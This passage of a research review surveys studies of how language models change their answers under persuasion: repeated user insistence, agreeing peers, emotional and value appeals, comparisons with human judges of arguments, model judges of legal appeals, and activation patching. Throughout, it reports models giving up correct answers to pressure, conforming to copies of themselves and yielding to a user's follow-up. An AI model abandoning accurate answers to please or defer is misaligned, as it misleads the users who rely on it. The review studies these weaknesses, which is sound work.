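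Persistence therefore changed GPT-3.5's answers more than the first message did. Some answers also switched back and forth between agreement and disagreement, so a count taken only at the last turn would depend partly on when the experimenter stopped. The drift may come from the oddity of a conversation with 50 near-identical turns rather than from the claim itself. Repeating a true statement or a neutral request 50 times would show whether length alone makes GPT-3.5 less reliable.

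The researchers then showed each model its own mistaken replies in a new conversation. The September 2026 University of Arizona news release *Study* reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected every one. These models could evidently recognise the errors once the pressure was gone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none of its four mistakes, but four is too few to conclude much from.

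The same release ranks DeepSeek-R1 as the model most easily swayed by a separate series of 33 increasingly forceful messages, which ended in insults. It attributes the ranking mostly to sarcastic replies that the researchers couldn't interpret reliably, so the result may reflect DeepSeek-R1's tone more than its opinions.

### Peers who agree

Hao and colleagues tested the effect of agreement among peers by varying how many of them gave the right answer. They used 250 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly twice. For each question, they showed the model four peers' answers without reasons. They chose these answers using the answer key.

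| Correct peers out of four | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 5.6% |
| One | 14.0% |
| Two | 61.2% |
| Three | 89.2% |

In the first two rows, three peers gave the same wrong answer. Changing only the fourth peer's answer, from another wrong one to the right one, raised accuracy by 8 points. One correct peer against three was therefore usually not enough. Accuracy jumped to 61% when the wrong side no longer had a majority.

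GPT-4o may have done more than count votes. If the two wrong peers in the third row agreed with each other, the votes were tied, and a model that only counted votes would have chosen the right answer at most half the time. GPT-4o did better than that, so it probably recognised some of the right answers.

Majorities can also be wrong, and the main experiment by Hao and colleagues shows how the two effects balance when the peers' answers are not arranged in advance. The next table covers the answers GPT-4o kept when asked again, and counts what happened to them after it saw only the other four copies' answers. The counts are calculated from the published rates. Wrong answers are included only if at least one other copy was right.

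| Other copies that shared the answer | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67 of 98 | 107 of 178 |
| One | 99 of 238 | 105 of 219 |
| Two | 81 of 362 | 86 of 253 |
| Three | 48 of 768 | 51 of 270 |

Copies that stood alone had negative selectivity, but switching still increased their number of correct answers, because they were wrong much more often than right. They contributed a net gain of 40 correct answers, out of 54 for the whole table. Switching can therefore be a sensible policy even when selectivity is low or negative, if there is good reason to doubt the listener's original answer.

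Support from other copies is much weaker evidence than support from independent sources. In this table, support from three of the four other copies has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.8. Four independent sources, each right three times in four on a question with two possible answers, would give a ratio of 9 if they split three to one. The ratio for copies is lower partly because the table covers only disputed questions, on which the copies were often wrong, and partly because copies of one model share its training and tend to make the same mistakes.

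Conformity did not increase steadily with group size. Hao and colleagues tested groups of 3 to 11 copies of GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions. The share of otherwise stable answers that changed to another copy's answer was lowest with 3 copies (21%) and highest with 11 (33%), but it rose and fell in between.

Showing a model several peers with the same answer also repeats that answer in the prompt. The six unattributed lines that Hu and Qu used changed two-thirds of right answers without mentioning any peers. To show that a majority persuades a model because it is a majority, an experimenter has to compare it with text that states the answer just as often and attributes it to nobody.

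## Testing appeals to values and emotion

Suppose a persuader tells a model that dying patients have a right to decide which risks to take. This is irrelevant to whether a new drug prolongs life, but it is one of the main arguments for hospitals offering the drug before its trials finish. An appeal to values therefore can't go on a fixed list of surface cues alongside length and position, because whether it is a cue or a reason depends on the question. The same is true of appeals to emotion, since a patient's fear is not evidence of a drug's effects, but suffering is relevant to what a hospital ought to do.

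On the factual question, a good reason to change one's answer is evidence about the drug, and an experimenter can check the answer against a key. The policy question has no key, so an experimenter can't calculate beneficial and harmful adoption, but can check whether the listener treats the value as a reason. A listener moved for a good reason should give the patients' right the same weight however the persuader words it, and should apply it to other drugs in the same position. It should also ignore the right when it is irrelevant to the question, and reconsider if someone replies that desperate patients are easy to exploit.

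### Emotional appeals on questions of fact

The best-known early test is FARM, which Xu, Lin and colleagues introduced in *The Earth is Flat because* (2024) and ran on models from 2023 or earlier. The persuader asserted a false answer, then sent three messages that all made the same kind of appeal. Logical appeals offered facts and reasoning, credibility appeals cited a trustworthy source, and emotional appeals tried to arouse feelings. Another version only repeated the assertion. FARM showed that models would give up correct answers, and later studies copied its method, including Huang and colleagues' study, which produced the heart-attack exchange.

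The method doesn't separate an appeal from the information in it, because the instructions for writing the messages allowed made-up facts in every kind of appeal. One of the questions that Huang and colleagues used was whether identical twins can be of different sexes. The logical message described a mutation and mentioned documented cases, and the credibility message attributed such cases to a genetics institute. The emotional message asked the listener to imagine holding a newborn boy and girl, but it also asserted that such twins occur. (The answer key says they don't. Doctors have in fact documented a few pairs in which one twin lost a Y chromosome early in development.)

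Huang and colleagues reused FARM's appeals but attributed them to a supervisor, had GPT-4o rewrite them politely or with statistics, or gave the listener a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) describing it as having low self-esteem. The table shows the share of answers each listener kept through four rounds, averaged over general knowledge, medicine and judgements about hateful posts, so lower figures mean more persuasion.

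| Listener | FARM's messages | From a supervisor | Polite | With statistics | Low self-esteem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.7% | 68.5% | 68.8% | 65.9% | 52.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.7% | 12.6% | 21.2% | 19.2% | 17.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.5% | 3.8% | 16.2% | 17.7% | 3.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 19.7% | 41.4% | 39.8% | 38.1% | 25.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% | 44.5% | 55.9% | 50.8% | 50.0% |
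| Qwen2.5-72B | 32.5% | 27.4% | 41.8% | 37.9% | 30.8% |

No addition helped the persuader with every listener. The supervisor made Llama-3.3-70B easier to persuade and Mistral-7B much harder. Politeness and statistics, which are supposed to help a persuader, made four of the six models harder to persuade. The rewriting may have damaged some messages, since people who checked a sample found statistics that contradicted one another. The self-esteem prompt had the largest effect on GPT-4o-mini, but it changes the listener rather than the argument, so its effect is weak evidence of how the model weighs arguments. These scores average over FARM's four kinds of message, so they can't be used to compare emotional appeals with logical ones.

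*On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares eleven persuasion strategies from psychology, including an emotional one. Each model was told to use one of the strategies to persuade a copy of itself of a false claim, such as that the writer Eugen Roth worked in Paris (it was Munich). The table gives the share of claims for which the copy ended up with the false answer. The figures for GPT-4o are calculated from its results by subject.

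| Strategy | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Falcon3-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None specified | 29.0% | 44.4% | 68.1% | 19.0% |
| Fluency (easy to read) | 40.8% | 53.2% | 76.1% | 30.2% |
| Scarcity | 41.6% | 46.1% | 69.3% | 22.6% |
| Repetition | 26.0% | 55.3% | 73.1% | 23.0% |
| Argument quality | 31.5% | 41.1% | 64.6% | 16.7% |
| Affective forecasting (future feelings) | 25.9% | 43.0% | 68.9% | 18.9% |
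| Flattery | 20.8% | 34.1% | 65.5% | 7.5% |

Ju and colleagues conclude that no strategy suits every case, and the middle of the ranking does vary by model. Scarcity added 13 points for Llama and less than 4 for each of the other models. But fluency came first or second with all four models, and flattery always did worse than no strategy. The emotional strategy made almost no difference to three of the models and lowered Llama's rate by 3 points.

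Telling the persuader to argue well helped only with Llama, but every claim it had to defend was false. The strategies also produced entirely different messages, with different invented facts. Because the persuader was a copy of the listener model, a low persuasion rate could mean that the listener resisted or that the persuader wrote badly.

Still, these results agree with the two experiments on insistent users, in which adding emotion helped little or not at all. So on factual questions, an emotional appeal seems to add little to a bare assertion of the false answer. GPT-4o-mini may have given in during the heart-attack exchange more because of the repeated claim than because of the grieving family.

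### Arguments about moral and political questions

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, tested appeals where values can be reasons. Half of their 60 questions were moral dilemmas, which a model wrote from principles in the philosopher Michael Sandel's book *Justice*. The other half asked whether to comply with requests that might be harmful. A model from another family argued with the listener for ten rounds using one of five techniques:

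- **Information.** It gives relevant facts.
- **Values.** It argues that the position fits values the listener holds.
- **Norms.** It says that most people agree, or would disapprove of disagreement.
- **Empathy.** It describes the perspective of someone affected.
- **Elite cues.** It says that high-status members of a group support the position.

Before and after the conversation, the experimenters asked the listener to choose between two positions and to give a rating from 0 to 100. The table shows how often the choice changed and how many points, on average, the rating moved away from the listener's original side.

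| Technique | GPT-5: changed | GPT-5: points | Claude Sonnet 4: changed | Claude Sonnet 4: points | DeepSeek-V3.1: changed | DeepSeek-V3.1: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 72.7% | 29.4 | 27.2% | 19.6 | 37.8% | 18.8 |
| Values | 60.8% | 35.6 | 22.8% | 14.4 | 41.7% | 21.5 |
| Norms | 62.9% | 32.7 | 22.4% | 16.0 | 41.1% | 22.8 |
| Empathy | 65.7% | 27.0 | 29.3% | 14.8 | 38.3% | 16.7 |
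| Elite cues | 64.4% | 31.4 | 15.1% | 13.5 | 42.2% | 25.4 |

The technique that changed a model's choice most often was information for GPT-5, empathy for Claude and elite cues for DeepSeek. For a fourth model, GPT-OSS-120B, the techniques were within 2 points of one another. The ranking also depends on the measure, since appeals to values changed GPT-5's choice least often but moved its ratings furthest. A choice changes only when the rating crosses the midpoint, so a fall from 95 to 60 leaves it unchanged, while a much smaller fall from 55 to 45 changes it.

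Geng and colleagues did not check how much the models' answers change when they are asked again without any attempt at persuasion, so persuasion may not account for all of these changes. A rating that starts near one end of the scale has little room to move except toward the other end, so even random variation would produce a positive score. The averages are also harder to interpret because they include questions about harmful requests, where a model that changes its choice may be relaxing or tightening a safety rule instead of revising a moral view.

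*Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) used a better control. For each of 30 disputed questions from history, politics and religion, the author wrote three to seven one-sentence arguments for one side. The sentences were plain and on topic, and the author checked them for false information. Each model replied to each question 50 times, and the majority reply counted as its answer.

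Llama-3.3-70B agreed with the position on 1 of the 30 questions without arguments and on 14 when given arguments in a paragraph. For gpt-oss-120b, the number rose from 1 to 12. Cisneros-Velarde then replaced the arguments with ones written for another question on the same broad subject. Agreement fell to 1 for Llama and 3 for gpt-oss-120b, so most of the increase had depended on the content of the arguments. Mistral-7B, however, agreed on 17 questions both with the original arguments and with the replacements. Its agreement fell back to 1 only when the arguments came from a different subject.

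This swap is a good test of whether a listener notices relevance, because the replacements have the same form and nearly the same length. It doesn't test whether the listener can tell strong arguments from weak ones on the same topic. It's also unclear whether a listener should change its view so much, since a persuader could offer such a list regardless of which side had the better reasons. The larger models' training data probably included most of the arguments and the replies to them.

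When another version of the prompt claimed that gpt-oss-120b had already agreed with each argument in turn, the model agreed with 17 positions instead of 12. The arguments were the same, so the increase came from the appeal to consistency.

In tests on moral dilemmas, *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) compared views presented as the user's with views presented as the model's own. No model gave the user's views more weight, so deference to the user doesn't explain everything here.

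### Changing the values without changing the facts

Very little of this evidence separates the effect of appealing to values from the effect of the information that comes with the appeal. Persuaders mix the two, whichever one they are told to use. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) measured this overlap in models that tried to persuade people. When told simply to persuade, the four models averaged between 3.0 and 3.4 on a score for appealing to morals and values. When told to use information, they still averaged between 2.2 and 2.6.

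Geng and colleagues tried to separate the effects of framing and information in an experiment where models read long political books, with nobody arguing with them. Grok 4 changed 90% of its survey answers after reading the conservative books in full, and also when the 200 sentences most closely related to each question were blanked out. The paper concludes that the broader framing caused the change. But Grok 4 also changed 90% of its answers when it read only the 50 most relevant sentences. Either part of the text was enough to cause the change, so the experiment doesn't show that framing matters more than information.

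The closest thing to a clean test is FRAGILE, a benchmark from *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026). It describes moral dilemmas, medical emergencies, court cases and conflicts between personal obligations, each with two options. After a model chose one option, the experimenters retold the situation to emphasise values that favoured the other, without naming those values. They compared this with a paraphrase that changed only the wording. Other versions changed how soon the consequences would arrive, or described an option more vividly. The table shows how often the choice changed, with the result for the plain paraphrase in brackets.

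| What the retelling changed | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values emphasised | 39.9% (18.0%) | 36.3% (21.4%) | 47.2% (21.5%) |
| Time until the consequences | 30.2% (23.3%) | 23.0% (15.9%) | 37.9% (19.8%) |
| Vividness | 17.4% (18.5%) | 8.6% (11.3%) | 14.0% (14.0%) |

Emphasising values changed choices more often than rewording did, by 15 to 26 percentage points. Vivid language, which might be expected to stir emotion, had no additional effect. Rewording alone accounts for about half the effect that a study without a rewording control would attribute to values.

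The facts may have changed slightly, however. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", which drops the claim that the post is harmful. A model rated the retellings highly for preserving the facts, but it presumably accepted changes like this one. FRAGILE shows that small models respond to the way a situation is told, and Hwang and colleagues report the same pattern in larger and closed models. But FRAGILE contains no persuader, so it doesn't show how models respond to somebody who argues openly from a value. Testing that would take two arguments with identical facts, one of which also includes an explanation of why those facts matter.

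The closest test of emotional appeals is in Saim and Jiang (2026), *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* They asked seven models to rate how acceptable an action was from 1 to 7, then added only the narrator's feeling, as in "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy". Positive emotions raised Qwen3-8B's ratings by 1.21 points on average, and negative ones lowered them by 1.15. Ratings from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash changed by less than a quarter of a point in either direction.

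The models' leniency toward remorse is defensible, since people also tend to judge an action less harshly if the person regrets it. Some of the change in ratings may have nothing to do with emotion, because ratings from Qwen3-30B and GPT-OSS-20B rose slightly even with negative feelings. A neutral opening such as "On Tuesday" would have shown how much any added phrase changes the ratings. Saim and Jiang report that people don't share the models' pattern, but they had only four human raters, whose individual average responses to negative emotions ranged from a drop of 0.26 points to a rise of 0.85.

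An appeal's success may also depend on which value it invokes. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, invited ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, to criticise each of ten basic values. A judge model scored the replies from −2 for criticism to +2 for endorsement. All ten models readily criticised tradition, conformity and achievement. None turned against concern for all people and nature, which averaged +0.79, or independent thought, which averaged +0.57. Models may therefore be more receptive to an appeal to fairness than to an equally good appeal to custom. However, Zhang and colleagues did not test whether arguments from these values change models' answers.

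## Comparing models with human judges of arguments

Questions of policy, morality and law rarely have established correct answers, so researchers usually show people the same arguments and check whether the model's judgments match theirs.

Agreement can mean several things. Suppose a teacher reads an essay that argues for shorter school holidays. She may consider it a strong argument, predict that it won't convince her pupils, and keep her own opinion because she already knew everything in it. A model's responses can come apart in the same way, so experimenters should ask three separate questions:

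- **Rating.** Does the model consider the same arguments strong as people do?
- **Prediction.** Can it tell whom an argument will convince?
- **Being moved.** Does the model's own answer change when it reads the argument?

Human judgments are the right standard when a model predicts which arguments will persuade people, because the prediction is about people. They are a weaker standard when a model rates arguments, because people often disagree about the ratings. When a model reads an argument and decides whether to change its own answer, it isn't clear that it should match people, since a model that changed its answer exactly when people do would also copy their mistakes.

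Many of these studies measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two judges would match if each kept the same overall mix of answers but ignored the arguments. If two judges each call half of the arguments strong, they will match 50% of the time by chance. If they actually match 75% of the time, kappa is 0.5. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. A low kappa between a model and a person doesn't show which of them judged badly, so it helps to compare it with the kappa between two people.

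### Rating an argument as strong

*Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala et al., 2024) reported that models did about as well as people at telling stronger arguments from weaker ones in online debates.

In May 2026, Ocampo and colleagues tested 12 open models on 13,952 pairs of arguments about 20 topics. For each pair, a crowdworker had chosen the argument with the better logic, rhetoric or contribution to resolving the disagreement, or declared a tie. The best model, Llama-70B with three labelled examples in its prompt, matched the crowdworker 53% of the time. Ocampo and colleagues reported this as a kappa of 0.49, which they called moderate agreement.

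That kappa is too high. The paper also reports a kappa of 0.29 for random answers and about 0.43 for always choosing the first argument, though both should score roughly zero under the standard formula. Random answers matched the crowdworkers 36% of the time. Using 36% as the chance level gives Llama-70B a kappa of about 0.27. Always choosing the first argument matched the crowdworkers 47% of the time, only six percentage points below Llama-70B.

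The rankings are better evidence. Ocampo and colleagues turned the pairwise choices into a strength for each argument with the Bradley–Terry model, in which

P(argument A beats argument B) = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

Llama-70B's ranking correlated at 0.48 with the ranking from people's choices, compared with 0.12 for always choosing the first argument and about zero for random answers. So the model's ranking reflected some of what people value, but there was a good deal it did not reflect.

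Only one crowdworker judged each pair, so nobody knows how often a second one would have agreed. Llama-70B agreed with the crowdworkers equally often on logic, rhetoric and resolving the disagreement (53% each). Perhaps the model, the crowdworkers or both judged all three by a single overall impression.

The larger models agreed with each other much more than with people. Qwen2.5-72B's ranking correlated at 0.82 with Llama-70B's but only 0.47 with people's. These models may detect merits that hurried crowdworkers miss, or they may share preferences learned from similar training data. A second model's agreement is therefore weak confirmation of the first one's rating.

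Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026) concluded in *ArgBench* that judging argument quality was the hardest of the skills they tested for models. They combined 33 existing datasets into 46 tasks, from finding the arguments in a text to writing counterarguments. They scored most tasks by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the items that belong under each label without adding many that don't. GPT-4.1, the best model they tested, scored 0.48 on judging quality, 0.56 on analysing reasoning (including spotting fallacies), 0.60 on finding arguments and 0.66 on tasks such as identifying which side an argument supports.

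Those scores are only roughly comparable, because some tasks offer two labels and others as many as 13. The quality labels are also less certain than most. One of the nine quality tasks uses the ratings from Wachsmuth and colleagues, whose three experts often disagreed. GPT-4.1 scored 0.50 on this task, and the best model trained directly on the ratings reached only 0.56. The small number of rated texts may have limited what those models could learn, but the experts' disagreement probably did too. Models were much better at detecting personal attacks, which are easier to define. GPT-4.1 scored 0.87 without training on that task, and the best trained model scored 0.91.

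Researchers can also write some arguments to be strong and others weak, instead of collecting ratings afterwards. Psychologists have done this in experiments on motivated reasoning, the tendency to reason towards a conclusion one already favours. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (January 2026) repeated such experiments with models in place of people, and most models did not consistently tell the strong arguments from the weak ones.

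### Predicting whom an argument will convince

An argument can convince one reader and not another, so predicting whether it will persuade requires some knowledge of the audience. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their opinions on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs. On each topic, the participants read three Reddit comments, gave their opinion again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were.

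Six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, then played each participant in turn. Their prompts included the person's demographic details, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and first opinion, as well as the same three comments. Three comments make three pairs to put in order, so the researchers compared each model's ranking with the person's by calculating

rank correlation = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ 3

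The averages for the six models were between −0.04 and 0.02, so the models' rankings were almost unrelated to those of the people they were role-playing.

Part of the reason is that people disagreed widely about which comments were convincing, while each model tended to favour the same comments whichever participant it was playing. If readers share few preferences, a model can succeed only by predicting individual tastes, and a person's age or personality score may reveal little about those. The fair upper limit for a model's accuracy is how well one reader's ranking predicts another's, which could itself be low.

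The models did better at predicting people's final opinions. On a five-point scale, their average error ranged from 0.64 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.90 for Llama-3.3-70B, and only Llama's predictions were significantly biased in one direction. But the prompt included the person's first opinion, and people often kept it, so a program that repeated the first opinion would be a useful baseline. When the models also had to guess the first opinion, all six models' predictions of the final opinion were significantly biased. Demographic details and personality scores made no consistent difference.

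The models also changed opinion more often than people did, but usually by less. In a social simulation with many rounds, these small errors could add up, because each round starts from the opinions the last one produced.

One of the experiment's tests can reveal a fault in the model even if people are poor judges of arguments. Half of the participants saw each topic as a positive statement and half as a negative one, such as "There should be no Universal Basic Income." The wording of the statement is no reason to react differently to the comments that follow, so a reasonable judge would respond about the same way to both versions. Real participants' support for a basic income fell by 0.43 points after the positive statement and 0.36 after the negative one, a difference that could be due to chance. In Gemini 3 Flash's simulations, support fell by 0.54 points after the positive statement and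 only 0.05 after the negative one.

### Being moved by the same arguments

The Reddit forum ChangeMyView records whether an argument changed someone's mind, which ratings and rankings don't. People post an opinion with their reasons, invite others to argue against it, and award a delta (Δ) to any reply that changes their view. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) uses 3,016 pairs of replies from the forum. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta.

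The researchers showed eight models the replies one at a time, told each model that it had written the post, and asked whether the reply had changed its view. Half of the replies had changed the real poster's view, so guessing at random would match the poster half the time. The models' answers matched the poster's between 54% of the time (GPT-4o-mini) and 59% (GPT-5.5), with kappas from 0.08 to 0.18. Random variation in the models' answers explains little of this disagreement, since seven of the eight models mostly repeated their answers when the researchers reran the experiment.

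Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and GLM-4.7 matched the posters almost equally often (54% and 56%), but Gemini accepted about 80% of the replies and GLM about 33%. A study that reported only agreement would not show this difference.

Chen and colleagues then asked each model to predict, as an outside observer, whether the reply would change the poster's view. All eight models became more sceptical. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite went from accepting 80% of the replies to accepting 20%, and still matched the posters 53% of the time. Its answer evidently depended more on its assigned role than on the reply.

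In both versions, the opinion belongs to the person who wrote the post, so neither measures the model's own opinion. The first-person version comes closer to testing whether the model is persuaded, but the model may be role-playing a reasonable poster. A direct test would be to ask the model for its own view before showing it the reply.

To find out what the successful replies had in common, the researchers fitted one statistical model to the posters' decisions and another to the language models'. The table shows an odds ratio for each feature of the replies. A ratio above 1 means that replies with more of the feature succeeded more often, and a ratio below 1 means they succeeded less often.

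| Feature of the reply | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links to other pages | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Fewer words in common with the post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Words of certainty, such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| Lists or bullet points | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| "We" and "our" | 1.03 | 0.90 |

People were more receptive to replies that brought in something new, while the models preferred replies that stayed close to the wording of the post. This resembles what Wan and colleagues found with web passages, where relevance to the question mattered most. The paper comparing people with models also says that models respond more to formatting, but the two estimates are almost identical. Only the models' estimate was statistically significant, probably because eight models supply eight times as many decisions.

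Matching human judgments is a doubtful goal for models, because people may reward features that don't improve an argument. Length was the best predictor of a delta among these features, and it may have impressed posters even where it added no reasons. Words of certainty were also associated with success among people but made no clear difference to the models. Writing "certainly" doesn't make a reply better supported, so the models' disagreement with people on this point may be a strength.

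Chen and colleagues also conclude that models undervalue emotional appeals. Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded posters 42% of the time and models 24% of the time. But there were only about 60 such replies, 1% of the total, so the true rate for people could easily be ten points higher or lower. Replies that combined reasoning, emotion and credibility were far more common and had the highest success rates, 57% with people and 66% with models.

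Deltas are an imperfect record of persuasion too. A poster reads many replies, and a good point won't change their view again if an earlier reply already made it, but the models read each reply alone. The dataset also counts a reply as a failure if it persuaded the poster only after further discussion. Each delta is one person's reaction, so even another thoughtful person would match the posters only some of the time.

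Arguments sometimes shift the judgments of people and models in the same direction. *Everything is Plausible* (2025) collected ratings of how plausible various answers to common-sense questions were, then added reasons, written by a language model, for or against each answer. Favourable reasons raised the average ratings of both people and models, and unfavourable reasons lowered them. This agreement is not very reassuring, because a language model can be prompted to write reasons for either side.

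### Two advocates and a judge

A judge should be open to argument but shouldn't decide a case by which side has the better lawyer. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested how far models meet this standard, using 15 real appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in every case, so neither outcome could be treated as the correct answer.

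GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. A judge model then read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, each by a different advocate, and named the winner. The researchers tested 20 judges, counting each reasoning setting of a model as a separate judge.

Chance decided which side each advocate argued for, so the merits of the cases should even out. An advocate whose arguments were no better or worse than its rival's should win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis therefore measure how far the results depart from an even split:

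persuadability = |wins for advocate A − wins for advocate B| ÷ (2 × number of trials)

If one advocate wins 75% of the trials, the score is 0.25. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the judges scored between 0.08 and 0.20. With about 100 trials for each pair, a judge that tossed a coin would average about 0.04, half the lowest score, because luck alone gives one side a few extra wins.

A low score can mean that a judge decided the case independently of the arguments or that it couldn't tell a good argument from a bad one. Suttle and Lillis ran two further tests to tell which. In one, they swapped the order of the parties, which shouldn't matter. In the other, they had each judge decide the case without any arguments, then showed it one of GPT-5.1's arguments for the side it had ruled against, either in a fresh conversation or as a user's reply to its decision. The table shows five of the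 judges. The second column gives the stronger advocate's win rate in the most one-sided pairing.

| Judge | Stronger advocate won | Verdict changed when order swapped | Changed by one argument, fresh | Changed by one argument, as a reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro* | 67% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, no reasoning | 90% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
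| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

*The last three columns are for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The first three judges are at their higher reasoning settings.

GPT-5-nano's verdicts were close to random, which is the only reason it looks the least persuadable in the first column of figures. Swapping the parties changed its decision more than half the time. When given a single argument, it switched to that argument's side 82% of the time, though some of those switches were due to instability, since its verdicts varied even with no arguments. Gemini also had a low score, but its verdicts were steady in every test, which suggests that it was relying on its own assessment of the case.

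Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted the opposing argument in a fresh conversation but yielded more than half the time when a user made it in reply. Kim and Khashabi found the same weakness to a user's follow-up in most of the models they tested. A courtroom format has an advocate on each side and no single user to please, so a model that judges well in that format may still be easy to persuade in an ordinary chat.

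### Legal content or rhetoric

DeepSeek's judge sided with the stronger advocate nine times out of ten in the most one-sided pairing. That advocate may have found better legal points, which a judge should consider, or it may only have written better prose, in which case the judge was deciding cases on style.

Suttle and Lillis tried two ways to tell these apart. In the first, they gave the advocates a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. If weaker advocates lose because they miss good points, the summary should help them catch up. The average persuadability score fell for 14 of the 20 judges, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

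A more direct version set two copies of the same advocate against each other and gave only one of them the summary. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight combinations of two advocates and four judges. GPT-4o, the weaker advocate, gained more from the summary, winning 61% of the time on average compared with 54% for GPT-5.1. So legal content probably affects the judges' decisions. But the summary may also have improved the advocates' phrasing, and even with it the judges strongly favoured some advocates over others.

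The second approach relied on the models knowing more American law than Irish law. The reasoning was that if judges respond to legal content, the quality of the advocate should matter more where they know the law well enough to assess it. As predicted, the scores were lower for Irish cases than for American ones in 34 of 40 comparisons. This is weak evidence, because a judge that knows the law well might stick to its own view regardless of the advocate, as the paper suggests elsewhere. With only five cases from each country, the difference could also come from the cases themselves.

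Arguments that relied mainly on the text of the law won more often than those that relied mainly on its purpose. But this may be because advocates turn to purpose when the text is against them, and so have a weaker position to begin with. As judges, the Qwen3 models favoured the advocate that made more separate points, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the one that made fewer.

### What the experts thought

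Two law graduates then compared 180 pairs of arguments. Both arguments in a pair supported the same side of the same case. The graduates chose the one they thought more likely to persuade a judge, which was not necessarily the one they considered sounder.

Two people with relevant training agreed on only 100 of the 180 pairs, a kappa of 0.12. That is within the range of the eight models' agreement with ChangeMyView posters. The tasks were different, but since trained people can agree this little, a kappa this low doesn't prove that a model judges arguments badly.

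Both graduates chose GPT-5.1's arguments most often, and so did the model judges. But the model judges consistently ranked GPT-4o as the least persuasive, while one graduate put Gemini 3 Pro last and the other put Claude Sonnet 4.5 last. Suttle and Lillis infer that the model judges respond to something the graduates didn't consider important. Because the two graduates agreed so little, it is hard to say whether this is a surface cue or a real merit.

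Suttle and Lillis also call for research on how persuadable models are on hard questions compared with senior lawyers and judges. Researchers could give the experts the same tests as the models, changing the advocate or the order of the arguments and counting how often their verdicts change. This would show whether a skilful advocate sways a model more easily than the experts, without assuming that the experts are right. Comparing verdicts would reveal little, since the judges in the original 15 appeals were themselves divided.

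## Checking whether the belief changed or only the answer

A model that gives in to an argument may have been persuaded, or it may just be repeating what the other side said. Psychologists make the same distinction for people. Someone who votes with the majority at a meeting may have come to share its opinion (private acceptance) or may still disagree (public compliance), and the vote alone doesn't show which.

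The distinction is harder to apply to a language model, because nobody knows exactly what it would mean for a model to go on disagreeing after it has changed its answer. Researchers rely on indirect signs of belief. They ask the model again where the other speakers can't see the reply, stop it before it writes any reasons, or examine the numbers inside it as it answers. These methods sometimes give conflicting results.

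### Swapping activations between two runs

A language model passes a text's tokens (word fragments) through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers, called its activations, that hold what the model has computed so far. Each layer has attention heads, small components that move information between tokens. A head gives each earlier token a weight, which is how strongly it attends to that token, and copies information from the tokens with the most weight. Even a small model has around a thousand heads.

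Activations that differ after an argument may have nothing to do with the changed answer. To find causes, researchers use activation patching. They run the model on the same prompt with and without the argument. They then repeat the run with the argument, but replace one component's activations with those from the run without it. If the model gives its original answer again, that component was carrying the argument's effect.

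Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, applied it in May 2026 to four open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They used 489 four-option factual questions, each with nine of FARM's false appeals. In the comparison prompt, the sentence "I don't have a preferred answer here" replaced the appeal. Their measure for each component is

restoration score = average of [P(correct answer, appeal present, component swapped) − P(correct answer, appeal present)]

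If the correct answer has a probability of 10% after an appeal, and swapping one head raises it to 57%, that head scores 47 points on that question. Most heads scored close to zero. In Llama-3 8B, the best of 1,024 heads scored 47 points and the next best only 12.

| Model | Correct answers lost to an appeal | Score of the best head | Score when only its attention is swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 47% | 47 points | 42 points |
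| Gemma-3 12B | 34% | 66 points | 57 points |
| OLMo-2 7B | 63% | 36 points | 27 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 36 points | 28 points |

Qwen3 has two such heads in the same layer, and swapping both restored 80 points.

### From the appeal to the wrong letter

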